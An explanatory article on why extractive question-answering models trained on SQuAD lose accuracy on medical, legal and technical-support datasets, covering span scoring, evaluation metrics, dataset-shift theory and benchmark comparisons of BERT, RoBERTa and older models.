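# Why extractive question-answering models trained on general text lose accuracy in medicine, law and other specialist fields

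## Extractive question answering, its general training data and the specialist test sets

In extractive question answering, a system receives a question and a document, called the context, and answers by marking one continuous stretch of the document's text, called the span. Given a paragraph about rain and the question "What causes precipitation to fall?", a correct system marks the word "gravity". Such a system can mark the wrong words, but it cannot produce a sentence that the document does not contain. Sengupta, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Language Model Generalization in Low-Resource Extractive QA*, give that as a reason to prefer extractive systems in medicine and law, where they judged text-generating models too likely to invent information.

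Most extractive question-answering models are trained on SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, whose questions are about paragraphs from Wikipedia. Good models score around 90 out of 100 on new SQuAD questions, but they do far worse on medical articles, contracts or technical-support documents without training questions from those fields. Specialist language is not the only possible cause. The specialist test sets also have longer documents and longer answers than SQuAD, many of their questions come from people who had not seen the document, and some questions have no answer in it. Explaining the loss therefore starts with how a model picks a span and how people built the data.

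### How a model marks a span

Most of the evidence comes from encoder models patterned on BERT, which Google released in 2018. An encoder model takes in its whole input at once and represents each token (a word or piece of a word) in its context as a vector, or list of numbers. It learns to do this in pretraining, by filling in hidden words in large amounts of unlabelled text. It then needs brief further training, called fine-tuning, on questions with answers.

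In the method that Jacob Devlin and colleagues set out in *BERT* (2018), the question and the context go in as one sequence, with marker tokens before the question and between the two texts. Call the vector for token i Tᵢ. Fine-tuning adds only two new vectors, S for starts and E for ends, and the product S·Tᵢ is token i's score as the start of the answer. A softmax, which turns scores into probabilities that add up to one, then gives

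P(start = i) = exp(S·Tᵢ) / Σₖ exp(S·Tₖ)

and the same formula with E in place of S gives the probability that token i is the end. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, describes the same arrangement as two separate layers, each of which turns a token's vector into one number. To answer a question, the system adds S·Tᵢ and E·Tⱼ for every pair in which the end j does not come before the start i, and returns the span with the highest sum.

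That sum has no term for answer length, so the design allows long answers, but developers often add a limit. The system in *Neural Arabic Question Answering* (2019) considered only spans of up to 16 tokens. That limit is generous for SQuAD, where answers average about three words, but it would rule out most answers in TechQA, a set of technical-support questions whose training answers average 48 words (Chakravarti, Castelli and colleagues, *The TechQA Dataset*, 2019).

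Each training question comes with its true span, and the loss for that question is

loss = −log P(true start) − log P(true end)

A model that gives the true start a probability of 0.5 and the true end 0.25 incurs a loss of 0.69 + 1.39 = 2.08. At 0.9 for both, the loss falls to 0.21. Training adjusts S, E and all the weights of the pretrained network to reduce the average loss. Everything the model learns from SQuAD about what an answer looks like, including its usual length, comes from the start and end positions for some 87,000 questions. Devlin and colleagues needed only about half an hour on one of Google's specialised chips to fine-tune BERT to an F1 of 91.0 on SQuAD.

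SQuAD 2.0 includes questions that the passage doesn't answer. For these, Devlin and colleagues set both the start and the end of the answer to the marker token at the beginning of the sequence. At test time, the system returns a span only if the best span outscores the marker token by more than a threshold, which the developers tune on held-out questions.

### Documents longer than the model can take

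BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, so a SQuAD paragraph of about 150 tokens fits whole. The articles in COVID-QA, a set of questions on coronavirus research, average 6,118 tokens (Möller, Reina and colleagues, 2020), so a typical one has to be split into at least a dozen pieces. The usual remedy is to slide a window along the document, run the model on the question with each piece, and keep the best span overall.

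Most windows cut from a long document contain no answer. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) split commercial contracts into windows for *CUAD*, and more than 99% of the windows contained no relevant clause. Models trained on them in the ordinary way typically learned to return nothing every time, so the researchers gave the empty windows less weight in training. A model trained only on SQuAD has not had this correction, because SQuAD has a far smaller proportion of passages without answers.

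Probabilities from different windows are also hard to compare. The softmax makes them add up to one in each window, even when the window holds nothing useful, so a poor candidate can get a high probability. Suppose one window contains the true start, with a score of 8, and a close rival at 7.5. Another window, with no answer in it, has a best score of 3 and 300 other tokens at −4. The true start gets a probability of 0.62, while the best token in the other window gets 0.79. The system in *Neural Arabic Question Answering* avoids this problem by leaving the scores unnormalised, so the true start still ranks higher.

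### Exact match and F1

Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, defined the two measures that most later work has used. Exact match (EM) is the percentage of predictions that are identical to a reference answer once punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the" are out of the way. F1 gives credit for partial overlap. It combines precision (the share of predicted words that occur in the reference) with recall (the share of reference words that occur in the prediction):

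F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Two SQuAD workers answered the same question with "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". If the longer answer is the reference and a model returns the shorter one, both predicted words are in the reference, so precision is 1. The reference has four words once "the" is removed, and the prediction contains two of them, so recall is 0.5. F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.67, and exact match is zero.

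SQuAD reduces this kind of penalty by giving each development and test question at least three reference answers and taking the model's best score against any of them. If "monsoon trough" is also on the list, both measures rise to 100%. COVID-QA has only one reference per question, so the same harmless difference in wording lowers the score more there. People do not always choose the same span either. When Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one worker's answers against the others' on the SQuAD test set, they got 77.0 EM and 86.8 F1, and most of the mismatches came from inessential words at the edges.

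Answer length also affects F1. If the reference is 48 words long and a model returns four words from inside it, precision is perfect but recall is one twelfth, so F1 is only 0.15 even though the model found the right place.

F1 scores are not always comparable either. For TechQA, Chakravarti and colleagues measure overlap in characters and give full marks for correctly returning nothing when a question has no answer. Since 150 of their 310 development questions have no answer, a system that never answers scores 48.4. For CUAD, Hendrycks and colleagues replace EM and F1 with the model's precision when it finds 80% or 90% of the relevant clauses. They count a prediction as a match if the words it shares with the reference make up at least half of all the distinct words in the two. Sengupta and colleagues apply the ordinary word-based EM and F1 to every set, which makes their results easier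 to compare with one another but not with the figures in the original papers.

### How SQuAD came about

Rajpurkar and colleagues randomly selected 536 of the 10,000 most prominent English Wikipedia articles, as ranked by links. After discarding images, tables and paragraphs shorter than 500 characters, they had 23,215 paragraphs. Crowdworkers in the United States and Canada, paid $9 an hour, then had about four minutes per paragraph to write up to five questions and highlight the shortest stretch of text that answered each. They produced 107,785 question-answer pairs.

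The workers who wrote the questions could see the answers. The instructions urged them to use their own words, and the interface disabled copying and pasting, but Chakravarti and colleagues still criticised the method because questions from people who have just read a paragraph share many words with it. A model can therefore often find the right sentence by looking for one that resembles the question. Rajpurkar and colleagues' pre-neural baseline, a logistic regression over hand-made features, picked the right sentence 79.3% of the time but reached only 51.0 F1 on the exact span, so finding the sentence within a paragraph was easier than finding the exact answer. Most answers are short. About a fifth are dates or other numbers, and another third are proper names.

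Researchers call SQuAD "open-domain", a term with two meanings. Rajpurkar and colleagues use it for answering a question from a large collection of documents, where the system must first find the right one. SQuAD is not open-domain in that sense because each question comes with its paragraph. Chakravarti and colleagues use the term for datasets on general subjects, such as those built on Wikipedia, but they also say that TechQA is not open-domain in the document-search sense. Below, "open-domain data" means question-answer data on general subjects.

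A "zero-shot" test of a SQuAD-trained model uses a dataset from which the model has seen no training questions, although it has already trained on tens of thousands of examples of marking answer spans, all from Wikipedia. Sengupta and colleagues also apply the term to text-generating models that have had no span training and simply receive a prompt with the document and the question. If the SQuAD-trained model scores low, it has failed to apply a learned skill to new material, whereas a prompted model that scores low may never have been trained to copy out an exact span.

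### Who wrote the specialist questions

COVID-QA is the specialist set closest to SQuAD in method. Its question writers were experts, but like SQuAD's crowdworkers they could see the answer as they wrote. Möller and colleagues recruited 15 volunteers with at least a master's degree in biomedical sciences, who marked answers in 147 scientific articles and then wrote a question to fit each answer. A medical doctor checked all 2,019 question-answer pairs.

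TechQA's questions come from users of IBM's support forums who had a real problem and had not found the document that solved it. Chakravarti and colleagues collected 276,968 forum questions and narrowed them to 15,918 in which the accepted reply linked to a Technote, IBM's name for its official support documents. Six annotators, only one of them a technical specialist, then used the accepted reply as a guide to mark the matching passage in the Technote. They discarded answers that were longer than ten sentences or spread over several places. Slightly more than 1,000 questions remained after annotation. In an agreement check on 100 answerable questions, two annotators chose identical spans only 61% of the time, with an F1 of 76.3, so even a perfect reader of Technotes would score well below 100. The documents supplied contain no answer to 150 of the 600 training questions and nearly half of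 the development questions.

BioASQ is a long-running challenge in biomedical question answering, in which experts write the questions and the supporting text comes from abstracts of research articles. The early release that Chakravarti and colleagues describe had 29 development questions and 282 test questions of four types (yes/no, factoid, list and summary). Only some of these suit span selection. A phrase in the abstract can answer a factoid question, which asks for a name or a quantity, but selecting a span cannot answer a yes/no question.

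CUAD, the Contract Understanding Atticus Dataset, uses descriptions of clause types in place of ordinary questions. Hendrycks and colleagues took 510 contracts of 25 types from public filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Lawyers chose 41 kinds of clause that matter in a contract review, such as governing law or the renewal term. Law students with 70 to 100 hours of training marked every relevant passage, and three further annotators verified each mark. For each category, the model receives the category's name and a sentence or two of description, which are the same for every contract and so don't depend on its wording. On average, about 0.25% of a contract is relevant to a given category.

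*DuoRC* (Saha, Aralikatte and colleagues, 2018) is a non-specialist comparison built from 7,680 pairs of plot summaries. Each pair has a shorter summary from Wikipedia and a longer one of the same film from IMDb. Crowdworkers wrote questions and answers from the Wikipedia summaries, producing the 85,773 examples in SelfRC. Other workers answered the same questions from the IMDb summaries, producing the 100,316 examples in ParaphraseRC. ParaphraseRC is much harder because its questions were based on a summary with a different author and different wording.

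### Sizes and lengths

Sengupta and colleagues computed the averages below, in characters, for all of these sets except BioASQ, from which they tried only a single example.

| Dataset and split | Questions | Average question | Average context | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, training | 87,599 | 60 | 754 | 20 |
| SQuAD, validation | 10,570 | 60 | 779 | 19 |
| DuoRC, training | 60,721 | 40 | 3,801 | 14 |
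| DuoRC, validation | 12,961 | 40 | 3,838 | 14 |
| DuoRC, test | 12,559 | 40 | 3,764 | 14 |
| COVID-QA, all | 2,019 | 59 | 32,082 | 93 |
| CUAD, training | 22,450 | 255 | 64,685 | 131 |
| CUAD, test | 4,182 | 260 | 46,848 | 120 |
| TechQA, training | 600 | 271 | 51,452 | 270 |
| TechQA, validation | 310 | 287 | 92,630 | 157 |

COVID-QA questions are as long as SQuAD's, but the contexts are more than 40 times longer and the answers about five times longer. In CUAD and TechQA, the questions are also over four times as long as SQuAD's, because CUAD questions include the category description and TechQA questions are forum posts with a title and a body.

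CUAD's test set has 4,182 questions, but they cover only 102 contracts, a fifth of the total, with one question per contract for each of 41 categories. A model that does poorly on a few unusual contracts therefore loses marks on dozens of questions.

The table's average answer lengths for TechQA, 270 characters in training and 157 in development, look too low. Chakravarti and colleagues found averages of 48 and 41 words, a modest difference. The figures agree if the character averages count every unanswerable question as an answer of length zero, since a quarter of the training questions and almost half of the development questions are unanswerable. In that case, the real answers average 300 characters or more. CUAD's averages may be low for the same reason, because its 13,101 marked clauses cannot cover all 20,910 pairings of contract and category, which leaves more than a third of the pairings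 without an answer.

Sengupta and colleagues' description of DuoRC also seems inconsistent with their data. They describe the two-plot version, in which the question comes from one summary and the answer from the other. But their 86,241 questions are close to the count for SelfRC, and their contexts of about 3,800 characters fit the Wikipedia plots, which average 580 words, far better than the IMDb plots, which average 926. If the data are SelfRC, the questions come from people who were reading the text, and the text comes from Wikipedia, both as in SQuAD. A good score on DuoRC would then be weak evidence that a model can handle text from outside Wikipedia.

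## What the theory of dataset shift predicts

SQuAD and the specialist datasets differ in their texts and in the rules annotators followed when marking answers. Research on dataset shift classifies these differences by which part of a probability distribution changes. The distinction matters in practice because unlabelled medical or legal text can help a model adapt to new documents, but it contains no information about which span an annotator would mark.

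### The kinds of shift in one contract question

A question-answering dataset is a sample from a joint distribution p(c, q, a), the probability of meeting context c, question q and answer a together. It splits into two factors:

p(c, q, a) = p(c, q) × p(a | c, q)

The distribution p(c, q) describes which documents and questions appear, and p(a | c, q) describes which answer annotators mark for a given document and question. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2011), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, define dataset shift as any difference between the joint distributions in training and testing. Under covariate shift, p(c, q) changes and p(a | c, q) does not. Under concept shift, the documents and questions stay the same but different answers count as correct. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of how researchers test language models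 on unfamiliar data, uses "full shift" for a change in both distributions.

Take a sentence from an invented supply contract:

> Either party may determine this Agreement by giving written notice of thirty days to the other, save that the Supplier may not do so during the Initial Term.

A SQuAD crowdworker told to highlight the shortest answer to "How much notice must a party give to end the agreement?" would mark "thirty days".

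The wording of the contract is a covariate shift. Contract drafters use "determine" for "end" and "save that" for "except that", and a model trained mostly on "determine" in the sense of "find out" may not connect the clause with the question. The question can shift too. A heading and description in the style of CUAD might replace it, such as "Termination notice: the period a party must allow when ending the contract". This removes the cue "how much", which points to an amount. In both cases the shortest correct answer is still "thirty days".

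In concept shift, the sentence and the original question stay the same, but the reference answer changes. A lawyer told to mark everything a client needs to see would mark the whole sentence, because the exception for the Supplier matters. Against that longer reference, "thirty days" gets an F1 of only 0.15, although SQuAD trained the model to give that answer.

CUAD seems to be a full shift, because its text is contract language, its questions are category descriptions and its answers are whole clauses. Moreno-Torres and colleagues described changes in both factors as "so hard that we currently consider them impossible to solve". The 2022 review presents the problem as more tractable, since a full shift does not have to attach two different answers to the same input. No SQuAD paragraph is a supply contract, so a model could in principle learn to give short answers for encyclopaedia text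 and whole clauses for contracts.

Adding information to the input can also turn concept shift into covariate shift. In the review's example, "it doesn't run" is a complaint about software but praise for mascara, and the two labels no longer conflict once the input includes the product type. Adding "mark the whole clause" to the contract question would have the same effect. Most question-answering datasets leave such instructions out of the input, although the annotators' instructions shaped every answer. In *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) separate shifts in language models into observable and unobservable components and argue that established methods address only the observable ones. Unstated annotation instructions fit their description of an unobserved variable.

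Papers use "label shift" in two senses, which causes confusion. In most of the literature, it means a change in how common each label is, while the inputs that go with each label stay the same. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) defines it that way. The 2022 review and the 2022 preprint of *To Adapt or to Annotate*, a paper on diagnosing shift in question answering, use "label shift" for what most writers call concept shift. The published version of *To Adapt or to Annotate* uses "concept shift" instead.

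### How much of a score gap comes from shift

A lower score on a new test set does not have to come from a shift at all. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, split the gap between an original test set S and a new one S′ into three parts. With L for a model's average loss, and D and D′ for the distributions behind the two sets,

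L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

The adaptivity gap, L(S) − L(D), arises because developers choose models partly by their scores on S, which can inflate those scores. The distribution gap, L(D) − L(D′), is the effect of the shift. The remaining term, L(D′) − L(S′), is sampling error from the particular questions in the new set.

The adaptivity gap for SQuAD is small. Miller and colleagues collected new Wikipedia questions by the original procedure and found that scores on them differed from the old ones by 1.5 F1 points on average, with no sign that developers had overfitted to the test set. The average 95% confidence interval from sampling error was ±0.6 points on 7,938 questions. These intervals widen in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, so the same spread of scores would give about ±1.2 points on COVID-QA's 2,019 questions and ±3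 on TechQA's 310 development questions. A fall of 40 or 50 points on a specialist set must therefore come almost entirely from the distribution gap.

The distribution gap combines the effects of everything that changes, from unfamiliar words to longer reference answers. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) gives a formula for the usual next step, which splits the gap into a part due to the new inputs under the old rule for answers and a part due to the new rule. For contracts, that would mean paying SQuAD-style crowdworkers to answer the contract questions under SQuAD's instructions. The model's loss of accuracy against their answers would measure covariate shift, and any further loss against the lawyers' answers would measure concept shift. Miller and colleagues did the crowdworker half of this design, using everyday text instead of contracts.

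Without that second set of answers, the split is much harder. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, point out that one can compare the answer rules of two datasets only on inputs that are common to both. Their method trains a classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs, and gives most weight to the examples that it cannot confidently place. It then divides the drop into three terms:

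- the loss from meeting more of the hard inputs that training did include;
- the loss from a changed relation between input and answer, measured on the shared inputs only;
- the loss on inputs that training rarely or never included.

The method for splitting the loss in accuracy between unfamiliar inputs and different rules for answers was tested on employment records and satellite images, where the datasets overlap. A Wikipedia paragraph about a disease may resemble the abstract of a medical article closely enough for the method to work. But a 40-page contract resembles nothing in SQuAD, so the two datasets would share almost no inputs, and the method would attribute nearly all the loss to unfamiliar inputs even if lawyers also had a different rule for what counts as an answer.

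### A limit on the error in a new domain

Learning theory gives a limit on how badly a model can do after a shift. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved it for binary classification, in which a model h assigns each input one of two labels. Apart from a term for finite samples, the bound is

error of h on the target ≤ error of h on the source + ½ d + λ

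where the source is the training domain and the target is the new one. The proof compares h with h*, the model in the same family that has the lowest combined error on the two domains; λ is that combined error. On the target, h can be wrong no more often than h* is wrong plus the rate at which h and h* disagree. That rate of disagreement can exceed its value on the source by at most ½ d, because d is defined as twice the largest such difference for any two models in the family. And on the source, h and h* can disagree no more often than the sum of their errors there. Adding these up gives the bound.

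The bound's terms apply to extractive question answering only by analogy, because choosing a span is not binary classification, though one can treat each candidate span as a yes-or-no case. The source error is the model's error on new SQuAD questions, which is low. The distance d depends only on documents and questions, so estimating it requires no specialist answers. Ben-David and colleagues train a classifier to separate source inputs from target inputs and estimate d as about 2(1 − 2e), where e is the classifier's average error rate. A classifier that does no better than guessing gives d = 0. One that errs 10% of the time gives d = 1.6, which adds 0.8 to the bound. A perfect classifier adds 1, so the bound no longer rules out any error rate.

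Contracts and Wikipedia paragraphs are so easy to tell apart that the bound probably permits any error rate for that pair. This does not mean a model will fail, because the bound is only an upper limit. A classifier can separate the two by the word "hereinafter", which may have no effect on finding a notice period. Ben-David and colleagues did not expect meaningful numbers from their own data either, given its size. They used the distance to rank domains in a set of Amazon reviews of five types of product, and found that a sentiment classifier trained on a more distant product type made more errors on clothing reviews. A similar ranking might hold across specialist fields.

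λ is the term in the bound that comes closest to describing concept shift. If crowdworkers and lawyers would mark different spans for inputs that the model cannot tell apart, no single model can match both groups, and λ is large. If the model can recognise a contract, one set of weights could follow both conventions, and λ might be small even though the rule for answers has changed. Measuring λ requires labelled target examples, and Ben-David and colleagues note that anyone with enough of those would not need to adapt a source model. They assumed that λ was negligible for the reviews they studied. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) replaces λ with the distance between the two domains' labelling functions, so a change in the rule for answers has its own term. Under that version, bringing specialist text closer to Wikipedia text in the model's internal representation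 is not enough if annotators label the two differently.

Covariate shift is a weaker assumption than it sounds. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example with inputs on a line. The training inputs sit at the odd multiples of a tiny step and all have the label 0, while the test inputs sit at the even multiples and all have the label 1. No input occurs in both sets, so no input has two labels, and covariate shift holds. The two sets of inputs are also extremely close by the measure d. Yet a model that sets a single cut-off on the line learns from the training data to answer 0 everywhere, and is wrong on almost every test input. Covariate shift and a small λ do not guarantee low target error either, unless the learner also has labelled target examples. Closeness and a small λ together are enough, with or without covariate shift. These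 are worst cases, and real medical questions are unlikely to be so extreme. But as in the example, the same article and question almost never occur in two datasets, so nearly any set of answers is consistent with covariate shift.

### Inferring the type of shift from 100 examples

Dua, Strubell and colleagues (2023), in *To Adapt or to Annotate*, propose a diagnosis that takes less work because it needs no model trained on the new field. In their system, which is trained on questions about Wikipedia, a retriever finds passages in a large collection and a reader writes an answer from them. The test uses about 100 labelled questions from the new dataset to measure how sharply the system's scores separate the correct passage and answer from the others.

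To test the inputs, the researchers use the retriever to score each question against the passages from all the examples, then turn those scores into a probability for each passage. They measure the Wasserstein distance from this distribution to two extremes, a uniform one in which every passage is equally likely and a perfect one with all the probability on the correct passage. This distance is roughly the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by how far it would move. If the retriever's distribution is further from uniform than from perfect, they count the inputs as compatible with the training data.

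Dua and colleagues test the output side in a similar way, using the reader's probabilities for a pool of candidate answers. Even on the Wikipedia questions, this distribution was closer to uniform than to perfect. They therefore take the reader's average distance from uniform on 100 Wikipedia examples, 0.2925, as a reference and subtract the distance on the new dataset. If the result is near zero, the reader's probabilities are about as concentrated as on familiar questions, and they take the rule for answers to be unchanged.

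| Dataset | Source of passages | Input side (above 0 = compatible) | Output side (near 0 = compatible) | Type assigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA | Wikipedia | 0.62 | −0.006 | No shift |
| BioASQ | PubMed abstracts | 0.30 | 0.177 | Concept |
| Quasar-T | Reddit | 0.20 | 0.169 | Concept |
| Quasar-S | Stack Overflow | −0.67 | 0.077 | Covariate |
| NewsQA | News articles | −0.20 | 0.180 | Full |
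| CliCR | PubMed abstracts | −0.88 | 0.235 | Full |

The two medical datasets, BioASQ and CliCR, fall into different categories although their passages come from the same collection of abstracts. BioASQ has ordinary questions, such as which disease involves Lewy bodies, while CliCR has sentences from clinical case reports with a blank to fill. The difference in category may therefore reflect the form of the questions more than the medical language.

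The output side is the weakest part of the test. Dua and colleagues give no cut-off for "close to 0", so 0.077 passes and 0.169 fails without a stated reason. More importantly, a reader may spread its probability over many answers for several reasons. A reader that cannot interpret "koilonychia" will do so even if doctors and crowdworkers would mark the same answer. The label "concept shift" for BioASQ could therefore describe unfamiliar vocabulary, which is a covariate shift. Dua and colleagues conceded in the 2022 preprint that determining the type of shift is "quite challenging". The evidence also covers only six datasets, excluding the study's one legal dataset, and comes from a system that writes its answers instead of marking spans.

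Dua and colleagues tested whether the type of shift predicted the gains from training on questions generated without any labelled examples from the new field. They expected sets with concept or covariate shift to benefit more than those with full shift, and on average they did, gaining 8.5 F1 points compared with 3.5. The medical sets do not follow this pattern. The better of two methods added 4.1 points on BioASQ and 4.4 on CliCR. It is also odd that generated questions help with concept shift, since they contain no information about how the new annotators choose answers. Cai and colleagues suggest collecting new labels for a large concept shift, and the 2022 review lists further training as one of the two usual remedies.

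### Unlabelled text or labelled questions

The theory supports a testable prediction about pretraining on unlabelled medical or legal text. If only the documents and questions differ from SQuAD's, the rule the model learned from SQuAD is still correct, and this pretraining should close much of the accuracy gap by teaching the model to read the new text. If annotators in the new field have a different notion of a right answer, the pretraining should help the model find the relevant passage, but the model would still mark "thirty days" where lawyers mark the whole clause. Only labelled examples or an explicit instruction that the model can follow would correct that.

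Concept shift may reduce accuracy at least as much as other kinds of dataset shift. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) cites a 2024 study that found concept shift to be the main contributor to lost accuracy across a wide range of machine-learning examples.

A large gain from unlabelled text would be good evidence of covariate shift, because the text contains no answers from which to learn a new rule. A large gain from labelled questions would be ambiguous, because they could teach the model a new rule or just expose it to specialist vocabulary and unfamiliar question forms. Cai and colleagues warn that inputs far outside the training data may require new labels even when the rule for answers has not changed. Enough labelled specialist data can also make the general data unnecessary. In one of Ben-David and colleagues' calculations, for a linear classifier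 with settings close to those of their review data, about 3,130 target examples were enough to make any amount of source data useless. That number does not transfer to encoder models, but the specialist sets are small compared with SQuAD's 87,599 training questions, and whether SQuAD still helps once specialist labels are available needs a separate experiment.

A more informative comparison would train a model on the unlabelled text first and then on the labelled questions, and examine how the labels changed its answers. Longer spans in places the model had already found would suggest concept shift. Answers in places it had previously missed would suggest that, after training on the unlabelled text alone, it still could not read the documents or questions.

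## Benchmark comparisons of SQuAD-trained models on specialist sets

The most direct evidence comes from zero-shot tests of SQuAD-trained models on questions from another field. Sengupta and colleagues ran such tests on four models, and the scores show how much accuracy is lost. Other researchers ran similar tests on news, trivia and film plots, which helps to show how much of the loss is specific to specialist fields.

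### Four models on five datasets

Two of the four models predate BERT. BiDAF (2017) processes text in order with a recurrent network and connects the question with the context using attention, which weights words by their relevance to one another. QANet (2018) replaces the recurrent network with convolutions, which combine neighbouring words. The other two are the encoder models BERT and RoBERTa. RoBERTa (2019) keeps most of BERT's design but was pretrained for longer and on more text.

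Each cell below gives EM, then F1.

| Test set | BiDAF | QANet | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 65.7 / 76.0 | 26.3 / 36.8 | 81.0 / 88.3 | 82.7 / 90.0 |
| DuoRC | 44.0 / 56.5 | 19.0 / 27.6 | 55.6 / 69.3 | 60.6 / 74.4 |
| COVID-QA | 17.4 / 38.3 | 1.0 / 5.8 | 22.4 / 42.1 | 21.9 / 40.2 |
| CUAD | 5.1 / 16.8 | 0.8 / 7.0 | 7.7 / 15.0 | 4.0 / 7.7 |
| TechQA | 0.6 / 14.6 | 0 / 7.7 | 0 / 9.2 | 0.6 / 5.9 |

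RoBERTa loses 16 F1 points on film plots, 50 on coronavirus research and more than 80 on contracts and technical support.

The ranking of the models changes too. RoBERTa beats BERT on SQuAD and DuoRC, but BERT beats RoBERTa on all three specialist sets, and BiDAF beats both on CUAD and TechQA. An earlier abstract, *Can You Answer This?* (Sengupta, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024), reported that transformers such as BERT and RoBERTa sometimes lose more accuracy in specialist fields than older recurrent and convolutional models.

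Sengupta and colleagues infer that RoBERTa overfitted to its training text, and they recommend BERT as the first transformer to try in a new field. The scores support this only weakly. BERT's lead on COVID-QA is 1.9 points, not much more than the sampling error of about ±1.2 points for a set of that size. BiDAF leads on CUAD, but its predictions average 5,261 characters and the reference answers average 120, so much of its F1 may come from chance overlap. The best evidence for BERT is its score of 15.0 on CUAD, against 7.7 for RoBERTa. But the comparison gives only one score per model, with no repeated runs to show how much the ranking varies by chance.

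### Checking the numbers

QANet's F1 of 36.8 on SQuAD is below the 51.0 that Rajpurkar and colleagues got from a logistic regression in 2016, so QANet probably did not train properly. Its scores on the other sets are therefore poor evidence of how specialist text affects accuracy.

On TechQA, BiDAF and RoBERTa each scored an EM of 0.625%, which is one exact match among the 160 development questions that have an answer. QANet and BERT had no exact matches. The reference answers are so long that an exact match was always unlikely, and one more would have doubled RoBERTa's score.

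CUAD has two very different scores for BERT. Its F1 is 15.0 in the table above but 4.6 in the runs that Sengupta and colleagues did with BERT models of different sizes. The likely reason is that the two sets of runs count different questions. The CUAD exact-match scores in the table do not all correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of the 4,182 test questions. They do if the total is 1,244, with 10 correct for QANet, 50 for RoBERTa, 63 for BiDAF and 96 for BERT. Those 1,244 are presumably the questions that have an answer. The SQuAD questions used for training all had answers, so the models never learned to return nothing, and they score zero whenever a contract lacks the clause. If the other 2,938 questions add only zeros, BERT's F1 becomes

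15.0 × 1,244 / 4,182 = 4.5

which is very close to 4.6.

The other sets fit this explanation. Two of the TechQA exact-match scores in the size runs, 2.58 and 3.23, equal 8 and 10 correct answers out of all 310 questions, so those runs seem to include the unanswerable ones. COVID-QA has no unanswerable questions, and the base and large models in the size runs score within three points of the first table's scores there. Both CUAD figures are low. The 15.0 reflects how well BERT marks a clause when the contract has one, but the 4.6 also includes a penalty for every clause the contract lacks, which doesn't reflect how well BERT reads legal language.

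### Larger and smaller versions of BERT

Larger models can retain more from pretraining, so they might do better on specialist sets if the problem is too little knowledge of medicine or law. Sengupta and colleagues tested this by training 29 pretrained versions of BERT on SQuAD and running each on the other four sets. Of these, 25 ignore capital letters and differ in vector length and in the number of layers and attention heads (units that each weight the words in their own way). As these 25 models grew, their scores rose steadily on SQuAD and DuoRC, but not on COVID-QA, CUAD or TechQA. Sengupta and colleagues attribute the DuoRC result to its text coming from Wikipedia, which was also part of BERT's pretraining.

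Two further models keep capital letters, which could help a model to recognise names. These are their F1 scores:

| Test set | Base (12 layers, vectors of 768) | Large (24 layers, vectors of 1,024) |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 88.6 | 91.1 |
| DuoRC | 66.8 | 67.5 |
| COVID-QA | 39.3 | 40.3 |
| TechQA | 6.6 | 7.1 |
| CUAD | 5.3 | 4.8 |

Doubling the number of layers adds 2.5 points on SQuAD and no more than one point on any other dataset. Between these two models, the score rises slightly more on COVID-QA than on DuoRC, so the evidence for a contrast between Wikipedia text and specialist text comes from the other 25 models.

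The last two models were pretrained with whole-word masking, which hides all the pieces of a word together for the model to fill in. Ordinary BERT pretraining hides individual pieces, so a model may see half of a long medical term and guess the rest. The two whole-word models, both large, scored 38.6 and 37.7 on COVID-QA, below the large model in the table. They scored slightly higher than that model on TechQA, at 9.0 and 7.6, and lower on CUAD, at 4.1 and 1.7. None of these choices comes close to closing the gap.

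### One line through 350 models

Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, ran the same kind of test on a much larger scale, using over 350 models and 16 datasets. SQuAD was the reference set. The other 15 include Miller and colleagues' new questions about Wikipedia articles, newspaper articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews, and sets on news, trivia, school exams and film plots. The only medical set is BioASQ, with 1,504 questions, and none covers law or technical support.

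The models range from 11 million to 175 billion parameters. Most were fully fine-tuned on SQuAD, but Awadalla and colleagues also tried training only a small part of each network, training on a few SQuAD examples, and two methods designed to make models more robust. Some text-generating models had no SQuAD training and answered questions either zero-shot or with one or four solved SQuAD examples in the prompt (in-context learning).

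Awadalla and colleagues plotted each model as a point, with its F1 on SQuAD on one axis and its average F1 on the other 15 sets on the other. Almost every model did worse on the other sets. They rescaled both axes with the logit function,

logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

where p is the score as a fraction. This stretches the scale near 100, where each further point is harder to gain. A rise from 90 to 95, for example, covers the same distance as a rise from 50 to 68. On these axes, the fully fine-tuned models fall close to a straight line, so a model's SQuAD score is enough to predict its average score elsewhere fairly well.

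A model might do well on new data because it is better overall or because it loses less than others of the same quality, and the line can separate the two. Awadalla and colleagues call the second property effective robustness and define it as the model's score on the new data minus the score the line predicts. Suppose the line has a slope of one on a logit scale and passes through a model that scores 80 on SQuAD and 50 elsewhere. It then predicts 69 elsewhere for a model that scores 90 on SQuAD. If that model actually scored 74, its effective robustness would be 5 points.

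Few things raised effective robustness. Encoder models, text generators and models that combine the two designs all fell on the same line after full fine-tuning, although the comparison is imperfect because their pretraining texts differed. Among BERT and GPT-2 models, size was not strongly related to effective robustness. Neither the two special training methods nor training only part of the network made a noticeable difference. Six runs of RoBERTa-large with different random starting points and data orders gave nearly the same result.

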